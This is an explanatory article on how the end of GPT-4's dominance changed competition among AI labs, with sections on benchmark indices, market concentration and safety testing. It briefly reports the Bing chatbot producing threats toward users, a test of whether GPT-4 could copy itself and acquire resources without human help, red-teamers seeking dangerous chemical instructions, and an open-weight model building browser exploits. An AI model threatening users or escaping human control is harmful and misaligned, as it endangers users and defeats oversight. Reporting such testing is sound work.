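# How the end of one model's dominance changed competition and safety among leading AI labs

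## How a lead in AI and a concentrated market are measured

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies train models not far behind theirs. The labs sell subscriptions to chat assistants such as ChatGPT, and they charge developers by use for access to models that the developers build into their own software. They also sell agents, which are models that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing a program, with little supervision. The labs spend most of their money on staff and on computing power to train new models and run the ones they sell.

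For about a year after March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored above every rival model, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and no model since has led for as long. Whether this amounts to an increase in competition depends on whether competition means how many labs compete, how close their best models are, or how concentrated the market is, meaning the degree to which a few firms hold most of the sales, users or computing power. One of these can change without the others. Counting labs is fairly easy after deciding how near the top a lab must be to count, but closeness and concentration are harder to measure.

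### Benchmarks on a single scale

The lead is the distance between the best model and the best rival model. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, can measure this distance, but any single benchmark is useful only for a while because it can't distinguish between models when it is far too hard or too easy for them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both problems. The early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older and far easier test.

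Their remedy is to estimate, from all available scores at once, how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It rests on one equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If model X took only an old benchmark and model Z only a new one, their scores can't be compared directly. But if model Y took both, its scores indicate how much harder the new benchmark is, so X and Z can be placed on the same scale. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so many models linked benchmarks in this way. They left release dates and computing budgets out of the fit, so the steady rise in capability over time is a result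 rather than an assumption.

A benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models of similar ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

The scale's zero and unit have to be chosen, because the equation fits the data just as well if one adds the same constant to every C and D, or stretches them all and shrinks the slopes to match. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so a point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Near the middle of a benchmark's range, one point adds about five percentage points to the expected score on ARC-AGI and about two on WeirdML. In Epoch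 AI's data from 2025, GPT-4 stood at about 126 and solved 92% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K but 1% of a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5, some 24 points higher, solved 91% of the mock AIME and 27% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI notes that when the index began, a gain of 5 points also corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

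Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this kind of reading. It likens the index to IQ, where the modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals and the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increment as the step from 85 to 100. The essay seems right that a point does not represent a fixed amount of real-world capability. The objection matters less for judging who is ahead, because stretching parts of the scale doesn't change the order of the models.

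The order of the top models is uncertain, though. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). In the data behind Epoch AI's earlier analysis of who had led, which ran through June, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead, with 161.3 to Claude Fable 5's 161.0. Epoch AI refits the index as scores come in, and a shift of one point is enough to swap first and second place. It uses the central estimates to count changes at the top and doesn't test whether the differences are statistically significant. It acknowledges that some leads end on differences within the intervals, and that a stricter count would moderately lengthen several of them.

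One model may be ahead of another even if their intervals overlap. Both scores depend on the same two anchors and many of the same benchmarks, so they share part of their uncertainty. A better test is to refit the index many times on resampled data and count how often one model scores higher than the other.

A single number also leaves things out. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse. The best model for writing code may therefore not be the one at the top of the index. The index also excludes price and speed. Labs can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which inflates their scores.

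### Votes by users

A second measure is based on people's preferences. The website Arena opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and, by May 2025, had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site shows the models' names only after the vote and discards any vote cast after the visitor has seen them, according to Contrary Research.

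To turn the votes into ratings Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from their matches. With ratings R on the scale familiar from chess, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with an opposing model in place of a benchmark. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and a model 20 points ahead about 53%. Most users would therefore struggle to tell apart two models separated by a small lead at the top of the table.

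Arena reports a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. It defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above its own. Suppose three models have ratings of 1,500, 1,495 and 1,480, each give or take 6. The first two intervals overlap, so either model could be first or second. The third interval, 1,474 to 1,486, lies entirely below the other two, so that model is third.

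Voters respond to an answer's style as well as its content. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, added answer length, headings, bold type and lists to the rating calculation as separate factors, to estimate a model's strength with their effects held constant. This corrects for some ways of pleasing voters, but labs have found others. For studying competition, measuring preference still has the advantage of being closer than a mathematics score to what makes people subscribe. It is a poor guide to whether a model could help with a cyberattack, because most voters never ask about that.

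### Months behind the leader

For deciding whether a lab has time for a delay, a lead measured in time is more useful than one measured in points on either scale. The simplest conversion is to divide the gap in points by the best models' yearly progress. Ho and colleagues did this on the original scale of their paper, where the ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of each other and the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. They concluded that these labs were easily within a year of each other and more likely a few months apart.

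Epoch AI estimates that progress on the ECI has run at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). For models without this ability, it found progress of 6 points a year. A gap of 7 points is therefore a lead of six months at the faster rate but fourteen months at the slower one. In another estimate, Epoch AI found that the pace rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15.

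Another way to measure a lag is to find the date when the leading model had the follower's current score. Epoch AI did this for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. The average gap to the frontier was 8 points, which is about seven months at 14 points a year. Epoch AI instead got four months, because it counted an open model as level with an earlier leader unless the leader was significantly better. When it required the open model's central estimate to be higher, it got six months. All three figures describe the same models over the same five months, so a lag in months should be reported with the method used. Even the largest figure may be too small, since labs do not always release their most capable models and the index only covers models that outsiders have tested. Using a similar measure, Epoch AI found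 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from four to 14.

An interval of 3 points either side of a score converts to about two and a half months of progress in each direction, which is longer than the typical lead since GPT-4 of about seven weeks. The ECI can therefore show with some confidence that a lab is half a year behind, but it often can't show which of two labs is ahead when both released a model in the same season.

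### Market share and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Market concentration describes how customers are divided among firms. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which squares each firm's market share in per cent and adds up the results. Squaring gives large firms disproportionate weight in the total. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* explains that the index approaches zero when many small firms share a market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it.

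If one firm has 80% of a market and two others have 10% each, the HHI is 6,400 + 100 + 100 = 6,600. If three firms have 30% each and a fourth has 10%, the HHI is 900 + 900 + 900 + 100 = 2,800. A market that went from the first state to the second would be far less concentrated, but its HHI would still be well above 1,800, the level above which American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated under the 2023 merger guidelines (U.S. Department of Justice, *Guideline 1*).

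The guidelines give an HHI of 2,000 for five equal-sized firms and 1,667 for six. For a given number of firms, the index is lowest when all are the same size, so a market with five or fewer sellers is always above the threshold for high concentration, however hard they compete. If only a handful of labs can train a frontier model, their small number almost guarantees that the market for such models counts as highly concentrated.

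In law, the threshold applies only to mergers. In a highly concentrated market, the authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points, though the companies may try to rebut this. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two firms' market shares, so a merger between two firms with 30% each would add 1,800 points. A lab that grows large by winning customers does not trigger the rule. A lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission said in January 2026 that the merger guidelines were helping the agency assess AI deals, as Brown reported in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (2026).

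Measured concentration depends on how one defines the market. A company might have most chat assistant users but a minority of developer spending, so the HHI would be high for chat assistant use and lower for developer spending. Where shares are hard to establish, the guidelines allow the authorities to count significant competitors instead.

### Level in capability, concentrated in sales

Four imaginary fields show how the measures can give different results. The lead is in ECI points, with the equivalent time in brackets, converted at 14 points a year.

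| Field | Labs | Lead | Market shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab far ahead | 3 | 12 points (10 months) | 80%, 10%, 10% | 6,600 |
| Three labs level | 3 | 1 point (under a month) | a third each | 3,333 |
| Ten labs level | 10 | 1 point (under a month) | 10% each | 1,000 |
| Ten labs level, one with most customers | 10 | 1 point (under a month) | 82%, and 2% for each of the others | 6,760 |

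In the second field, no lab has a significant lead, but three companies hold the whole market. If they all raised their prices or all left out the same safety test, customers would have no other supplier. The last field has ten labs with almost equal models and is more concentrated than the first. That can happen when customers stay with a supplier out of habit or because of switching costs, which are the money, time or stored history they would lose by changing. The first field is the clearest case of dominance, meaning a lead so large and lasting that rivals do not limit the leader's prices or timing. The big company in the last field has customers who are slow to leave, but it must still keep up with nine rivals.

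How much a lab gains by releasing early depends on the same habits and costs. A first-mover advantage is the lasting gain a firm gets from releasing before its rivals. A lead of a few weeks can be very valuable if customers who come for a new model tend to stay after rivals have matched it. Otherwise, the lab gets only a few weeks of extra sales.

Close competition can lead to a race to the bottom. Suppose two labs each want to spend ten weeks testing a model for dangerous abilities. One cuts this to six weeks to release first, and the other does the same to keep up. Neither gains a lead, and both test for four weeks less than they wanted. Close competition need not end this way, since labs can also compete on price, or on reliability if buyers care about it. But a delay matters more when a lead is small. With the frontier rising by 14 points a year, four extra weeks of testing set a lab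 back by about one point, which is a small part of a twelve-point lead but all of a one-point lead.

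## March 2023 to February 2024: GPT-4 ahead of every rival

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, which had made the company widely known. GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5, the older model that ChatGPT had run on. On a simulated American bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of human candidates and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Rivals were also well behind. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% right, compared with 70.7% for the best language model from another lab. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, GPT-4 scored 67% and the best rival 26%. These comparisons leave out any stronger models that rivals had trained but not yet described in public.

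### How long the lead was

The table gives the scores of four later rivals on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126.2. It also converts each rival's gap from GPT-4 into months, using both of Epoch AI's estimates of the rate of progress in this period.

| Rival model | Released | ECI | Points behind GPT-4 | Months at 6 points a year | Months at 8 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
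| PaLM 2-L (Google) | May 2023 | 114.7 | 11.5 | 23 | 17 |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | July 2023 | 119.5 | 6.7 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude Instant (Anthropic) | August 2023 | 121.1 | 5.1 | 10 | 8 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral AI) | February 2024 | 121.0 | 5.2 | 10 | 8 |

Based on Claude 2's score, GPT-4's lead was about 13 months at the slower speed. But Anthropic's Claude Instant scored higher only a month later, which cuts the estimate to eight to ten months. Claude Instant was smaller and cheaper than Claude 2, so its higher score may be partly noise.

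At the end of February 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus became the first rival to score above GPT-4, ending a lead of about a year, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports. Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points higher, and the two models' 90% intervals overlap almost completely, so Anthropic had caught up but not moved clearly ahead.

No rival's central estimate reached that of the original GPT-4 for more than eleven months. Anthropic was arguably nearly level much earlier, because the updated GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 121.9, less than a point above Claude Instant.

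### Seven months of testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. That month it began recruiting outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour. More than 50 experts took part, from fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. Some tried to get instructions for making dangerous chemicals, and OpenAI then trained the model to refuse such requests. By OpenAI's own measurements, the final version complied with forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

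The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire money or other resources without human help. The versions it tested could not. However, the centre did not have the final version, which OpenAI acknowledged was better at some of the relevant skills, and it could not train the model further for the task, as a determined user might. OpenAI wrote that the centre would need to test the final version and train it for the task before anyone could reliably judge the released model. The test for one of the most serious risks was therefore still incomplete after seven months.

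### High prices and few details

OpenAI charged developers 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of input to GPT-4 and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens of output. A token is a short piece of text, averaging about three-quarters of an English word. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) lists June 2023 prices of 0.15 and 0.2 cents for the model behind the ordinary ChatGPT. A request of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 therefore cost 6 cents with GPT-4 and 0.25 cents with the older model.

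A shortage of computing power, as well as a lack of rivals, could explain a price 24 times as high. In its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI said it expected to be "severely capacity constrained". It put developers on a waiting list and limited how much paying ChatGPT subscribers could use the model. A company that can't serve everyone would charge a lot even if it had competitors. OpenAI also cut its prices in November 2023, before any rival had matched GPT-4, so it doesn't seem to have needed an equal competitor to lower them.

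OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, design, training data, training method, or the computing power used to train it. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Either would be a reason to withhold the same facts, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more. This secrecy broke with earlier practice in the field. In 2017, Google had published the Transformer, the design on which GPT-4 and its rivals are based. But when Google released PaLM 2 two months after GPT-4, it also withheld the model's size and design.

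### How Google and Microsoft reacted

Google's emergency response to ChatGPT began before GPT-4 came out. In December 2022 its management declared a "code red" and moved teams onto new AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*. Google planned to present more than 20 new products and a version of its search engine with chatbot features in 2023, Deccan Herald reported, citing slides seen by The New York Times. Managers also wanted every major Google service with more than a billion users to include generative AI (AI that produces text or images) within months, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Decoder.

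The slides also show that Google planned a fast-track review, called the "Green Lane", to push the employees who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. Google also intended to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in a release. The slides are direct evidence that Google meant to loosen its checks when it thought it was falling behind, though they don't show how much testing it actually dropped.

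Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and could use its models, but it was far behind Google in web search. In early February 2023 it launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Within two weeks it limited conversations to five exchanges, because the chatbot had produced threats and declarations of love in longer ones. On 14 March Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4 for weeks, according to The AI Report's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Unveiled*. Members of the public had therefore been using a version of GPT-4 about a month before OpenAI announced it, and OpenAI was still running adversarial tests of its launch version on 10 March. Although OpenAI had the best model, part of the release schedule depended on a partner that was trying to catch up in search.

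### The letter asking for a pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and called on governments to impose the pause if labs did not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

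The letter asked for a limit that would bind every lab at once, because a lab that paused alone would fall behind. But the limit would have restricted OpenAI more than its rivals, since they could have kept training until they reached GPT-4's level, while OpenAI could not have trained a stronger model. If OpenAI's lead was between eight and 13 months, a six-month pause would have used up between about half and three-quarters of it.

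No leading lab announced a pause in response. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail.

### Why the market looked likely to concentrate

OpenAI was so far ahead that it was reasonable to ask whether any rival would catch up. In September 2023, the policy researcher Jai Vipra and the economist Anton Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several can.

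Their argument starts with the cost of training, which a lab has to pay before it can sell anything. They cite an estimate of more than $100 million for GPT-4. Answering one more request costs very little by comparison. Suppose training costs $100 million and each answer costs one cent. A lab that sells a billion answers has an average cost of 11 cents per answer, while a lab that sells ten billion has an average cost of two cents. The smaller lab can't match the larger one's price without making a loss.

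The same model can plan a holiday or check a program for errors, so a lab can spread its training costs over many industries. A company that builds a model for only one industry has fewer customers to cover its costs. Users' conversations can also provide data for improving the model, and a better model attracts more users, although Vipra and Korinek thought this effect was still fairly small in 2023.

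A newcomer would also struggle to get chips and staff. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Google was Anthropic's preferred one. Few engineers knew how to build the largest models, and most of them already worked for the leading labs, so a new lab had to pay enough to hire them away. Secrecy like OpenAI's about GPT-4 made it harder to copy the leaders' methods instead of hiring their staff.

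Vipra and Korinek therefore expected one lab or a few to supply the best models, with strong competition among weaker ones. A Google engineer had argued the opposite in a memo that leaked in May 2023, saying that neither Google nor OpenAI had lasting protection from competitors because small open models could come close to the large ones by training on their answers. Vipra and Korinek replied with research showing that such imitations did well on general requests but lacked the range of the originals.

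Vipra and Korinek's argument explains why there would be few leading labs better than it explains why one lab would stay ahead. The leader must pay to train each new generation of models, and Google could afford that as well as OpenAI could. Vipra and Korinek wrote that costs in 2023 were too low to keep competitors out for long at the level models had then reached. They also thought a first-mover advantage would last only if the leader kept investing heavily in products, marketing and distribution. Both points fit what had happened by February 2024. They published a revised analysis later that year.

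They were also unsure whether concentration would be good for safety. Rivals might neglect safety research to be first, so a single responsible developer could be better than a race. But a few very profitable labs could afford to build more dangerous models sooner, and could use their influence to weaken regulation.

To keep the market open to newcomers, they therefore wanted competition authorities to examine deals between labs and suppliers of computing power, collect cost data to detect prices meant to drive out rivals, and make it easier for staff to change employers. Breaking up companies would be a last resort. They also suggested regulating the leading labs somewhat like public utilities, with safety audits, compulsory disclosure and equal access for customers. Rules to make models interchangeable would help customers switch between them. Labs might also have to spend a set proportion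 on safety research, much as banks must hold capital against losses.

These two sets of remedies can conflict. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for a small lab as for a large one, so strict safety rules can protect the leader from competition. Vipra and Korinek accepted this effect and left competition authorities to offset it. They also asked the authorities to explain which safety agreements between competitors are legal, since labs might otherwise avoid useful ones.

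### Whether the lead made OpenAI cautious

In theory, a lab with a secure lead can be more cautious. GPT-4's long lead makes it the best available test of this idea. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training it, which supports the idea, especially since testers of some later models had much less time.

OpenAI was already worried about competition before it released GPT-4. In the model's technical report, it described the danger of "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards" and gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work. It also hired forecasters with good track records to predict how different ways of releasing GPT-4 would affect the pace of AI development elsewhere. They predicted that the release would speed up development less if OpenAI waited another six months or launched the model more quietly, but OpenAI still released it in March 2023.

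In hindsight, OpenAI could have released GPT-4 later without losing first place. If rivals had kept to the same schedule, GPT-4 would still have been about five points ahead in September 2023 and would have led for another five months. But OpenAI would have lost revenue and experience with users by waiting. It also could not feel secure in its lead in March, because it could not know how far behind the others were. Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4, and Google had models that it had not made public.

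OpenAI's later releases fit the idea somewhat better. GPT-4 Turbo, announced in November 2023, scored 126.0, almost the same as the original GPT-4. OpenAI did not release a model with a higher score until April 2024, when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo reached 127.6, less than six weeks after Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI may have felt little pressure to release a better model while it was ahead. But it was also short of computing power and working on cheaper models, and a new generation takes a long time to train. Six weeks is too short to develop a new model from scratch, so Anthropic's release can at most have affected when OpenAI released a model already well into development.

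The evidence that falling behind makes a company less careful is more direct, because Google wrote down its plan to accept more risk. A small experiment is consistent with this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) linked unsafe choices in a simplified two-player race to a player's position and the opponent's actions, though these results came from exploratory analyses of a short game.

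## Since early 2024: first place passes between labs

Claude 3 Opus led the ECI for 40 days, until OpenAI retook first place on 9 April 2024 with a new version of GPT-4 Turbo. In a July 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, after GPT-4's 352 days, was 98 days, held by o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models after GPT-4 and found that their median time in first place was about seven weeks.

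The Decoder took these figures as a sign that competition had become much fiercer. That is partly right, but a new leading model does not always mean a new leading company. Epoch AI's count went up by one when GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 in October 2025, although both models were OpenAI's.

### First place by company

Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 also contain 17 changes of leader, the last to Claude Fable 5. In eight of these, one OpenAI model replaced another, so only nine moved first place to a different company.

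Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026). Astra took first place on the index with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The previous record was Astra's 169, revised from 166 after updates to the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

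| In first place from | Company | Leading models | Points above the previous leader | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | – | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 1.1 | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 6.6 | 200 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 16 |
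| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 2.4 | 216 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 2.0 | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.8 | 86 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 67 |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | – |

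The points refer to the first model in each row. Gemini 2.5 Pro's release date is also six days later in the newer data than in the July analysis, which adds six days to OpenAI's time in first place with o1.

OpenAI held first place on 668 of the 831 days from 29 February 2024 to 9 June 2026, or 80%. Anthropic held it for 124 days and Google for 39. If the count runs to 9 November 2026, OpenAI's share falls to 75% (735 of 984 days), with 21% for Anthropic and 4% for Google. A company's median stay in first place was 11 weeks, and three of OpenAI's runs lasted about six months or longer.

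Two close results affect these shares. If the July data were right and Claude Fable 5 never passed GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's share to November would be 83%. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were tied at 169. Even if Anthropic had led every day after 3 September, OpenAI would still have led on 68% of days.

OpenAI lost its dominance in early 2024 but remained the usual leader until June 2026. Over the next five months, Anthropic led for 86 days and OpenAI for 67. No fourth company has been first on the index. xAI came closest in July 2025, when Grok 4 scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's o3-pro.

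### How far ahead the leaders were

Most new leaders scored only slightly higher than the models they replaced. In 15 of the 17 changes of leader up to June 2026, the uncertainty ranges of the old and new leaders overlap, as they do for Claude 3 Opus (126.5) and GPT-4 (126.2). The exceptions are o1-mini and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models to lead. The median gain was two points, or about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year.

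In November 2026 Epoch AI adopted a statistical method that estimates how likely one model is to be better than another, even when the ranges around their scores overlap. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same rounded score in October, and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which was three points lower. Judging by these cases, a three-point lead is probably real, but a lead of less than one point could easily be noise. Scores from 2024 are less certain because their ranges are wider.

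OpenAI's lead also depends on whether one counts its "Pro" models, which use more computing power per answer and cost more. In late May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was four points behind GPT-5.5 Pro but only one point behind the ordinary GPT-5.5.

The largest lead over another company after GPT-4 came in December 2024, when OpenAI released o1. The model scored 142.7, which was 7.5 points above the best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 135.2. This gap was wider than the one between GPT-4 and Claude Instant in 2023. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek cut it to 3.0 points with its reasoning model R1, and on 24 February Anthropic cut it to 0.9 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI had gained a lead of about six months and lost nearly all of it in ten weeks, whereas GPT-4's rivals had needed more than eleven months to catch up.

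This comparison is better evidence of closer competition than the number of changes in first place. Labs can still make large jumps, but their rivals now match them much sooner. Claude Fable 5.2's five-point gain in November 2026 was worth a little over four months. By the time *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) was published later that month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had joined Fable 5.2 in the top two on the index.

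### The labs behind the top two

The gaps were much larger below second place. On 9 June 2026, OpenAI was about three weeks behind Anthropic, but Google was nearly seven months behind. The table compares each company's best model with Claude Fable 5 on that day and on 1 September, using Epoch AI's September scores and converting score gaps into time at 14 points a year.

| Company | Best model on 9 June | Points behind | Time behind | Best model on 1 September | Points behind | Time behind |
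|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.8 | 3 weeks | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.8 | 3 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9 | 7 months | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.4 | 5 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 8.9 | 8 months | Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.1 | 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 9.9 | 9 months | Muse Spark 1.2 | 7.3 | 6 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 10.4 | 9 months | Grok 4.6 | 6.3 | 5 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 11.5 | 10 months | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 4 months |
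| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.2 | 11 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 7.3 | 6 months |

The trailing companies caught up partly because the leaders did not improve. No newly released model beat Claude Fable 5 in those twelve weeks, while six other companies improved on their own previous best. The leaders moved ahead again in the autumn, so the size of the gap depends a lot on the week it is measured.

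Google's position changed especially fast. It released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October with a score of 166, three points behind the joint leaders. According to Mantell and Stewart, this was the closest Google had been to the lead since February. When Fable 5.2 came out four weeks later, Argon was eight points behind the new leader.

Google did return to first place in October, but on a different index. Its Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on the revised Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company (Linford, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops an AI index reshaped by hidden tests*, 2026). The revision moved 60% of the tests out of public view, which makes it harder for labs to tune their models to the questions. Revising an index can also change the winner. Le Recul found that comparisons in which Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra 66 to 61 used an outdated version of a leading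 independent index. On the version current in September, both models scored 53.

The ranking also varies by type of work. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but rates it poorly at software engineering.

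More companies are now close to the top. At the end of February 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a scored model within six months of the best one. Mistral was third, eight to eleven months behind at the rates of progress then, although the index has no score for Google's largest model from those months. By September 2026, eight companies were within about six months. These scores don't measure how the companies divided sales or computing power.

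### Chinese and open-weight models

Three of those eight companies (Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek) are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored higher than the best American model of February but lower than the best of March, so it was a little over four months behind. Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, which puts Kimi K3 at the short end of that range.

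Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but Chinese companies also keep some models closed. At the end of May 2026 the best Chinese model was Qwen3.7-Max, which outsiders could use only through Alibaba's servers. It was 2.5 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model.

Open-weight models have not been closing the gap overall. Epoch AI put their average lag at four months in early 2026, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The real gap may be larger, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests.

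In October 2026, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Mantell and Stewart compared models on a version of the ECI that uses only cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, about the same as the leading closed models of March and April, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 171. Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 still built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser in a sealed test environment, for about $1,000 each. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it.

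Limited access to chips is one likely reason Chinese labs lag behind. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese labs have still stayed within months of the leaders, so computing power can't be the only factor.

### Why rivals caught up

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, the 2024 revision of their 2023 market analysis, Korinek and Vipra wrote that 16 labs had produced a model better than the original GPT-4. They described competition as fierce, but still thought the high fixed cost of training could concentrate the market later. On the ECI, only eight companies other than OpenAI had passed GPT-4 by the end of 2024: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, Microsoft, xAI and DeepSeek. Part of the difference may be because the index has no score for some other strong models of that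 year, such as Yi-Lightning from the Chinese company 01.AI.

OpenAI's management also came to describe the field differently. In a May 2025 letter to staff, Sam Altman explained why OpenAI wanted to replace the structure that capped its investors' profits. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one company might dominate the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), but no longer did now that many good companies were pursuing it. Altman was arguing for a change that would help OpenAI raise money, so the letter is weak evidence of its rivals' strength, but it does show that OpenAI was no longer planning around the prospect of a single winner.

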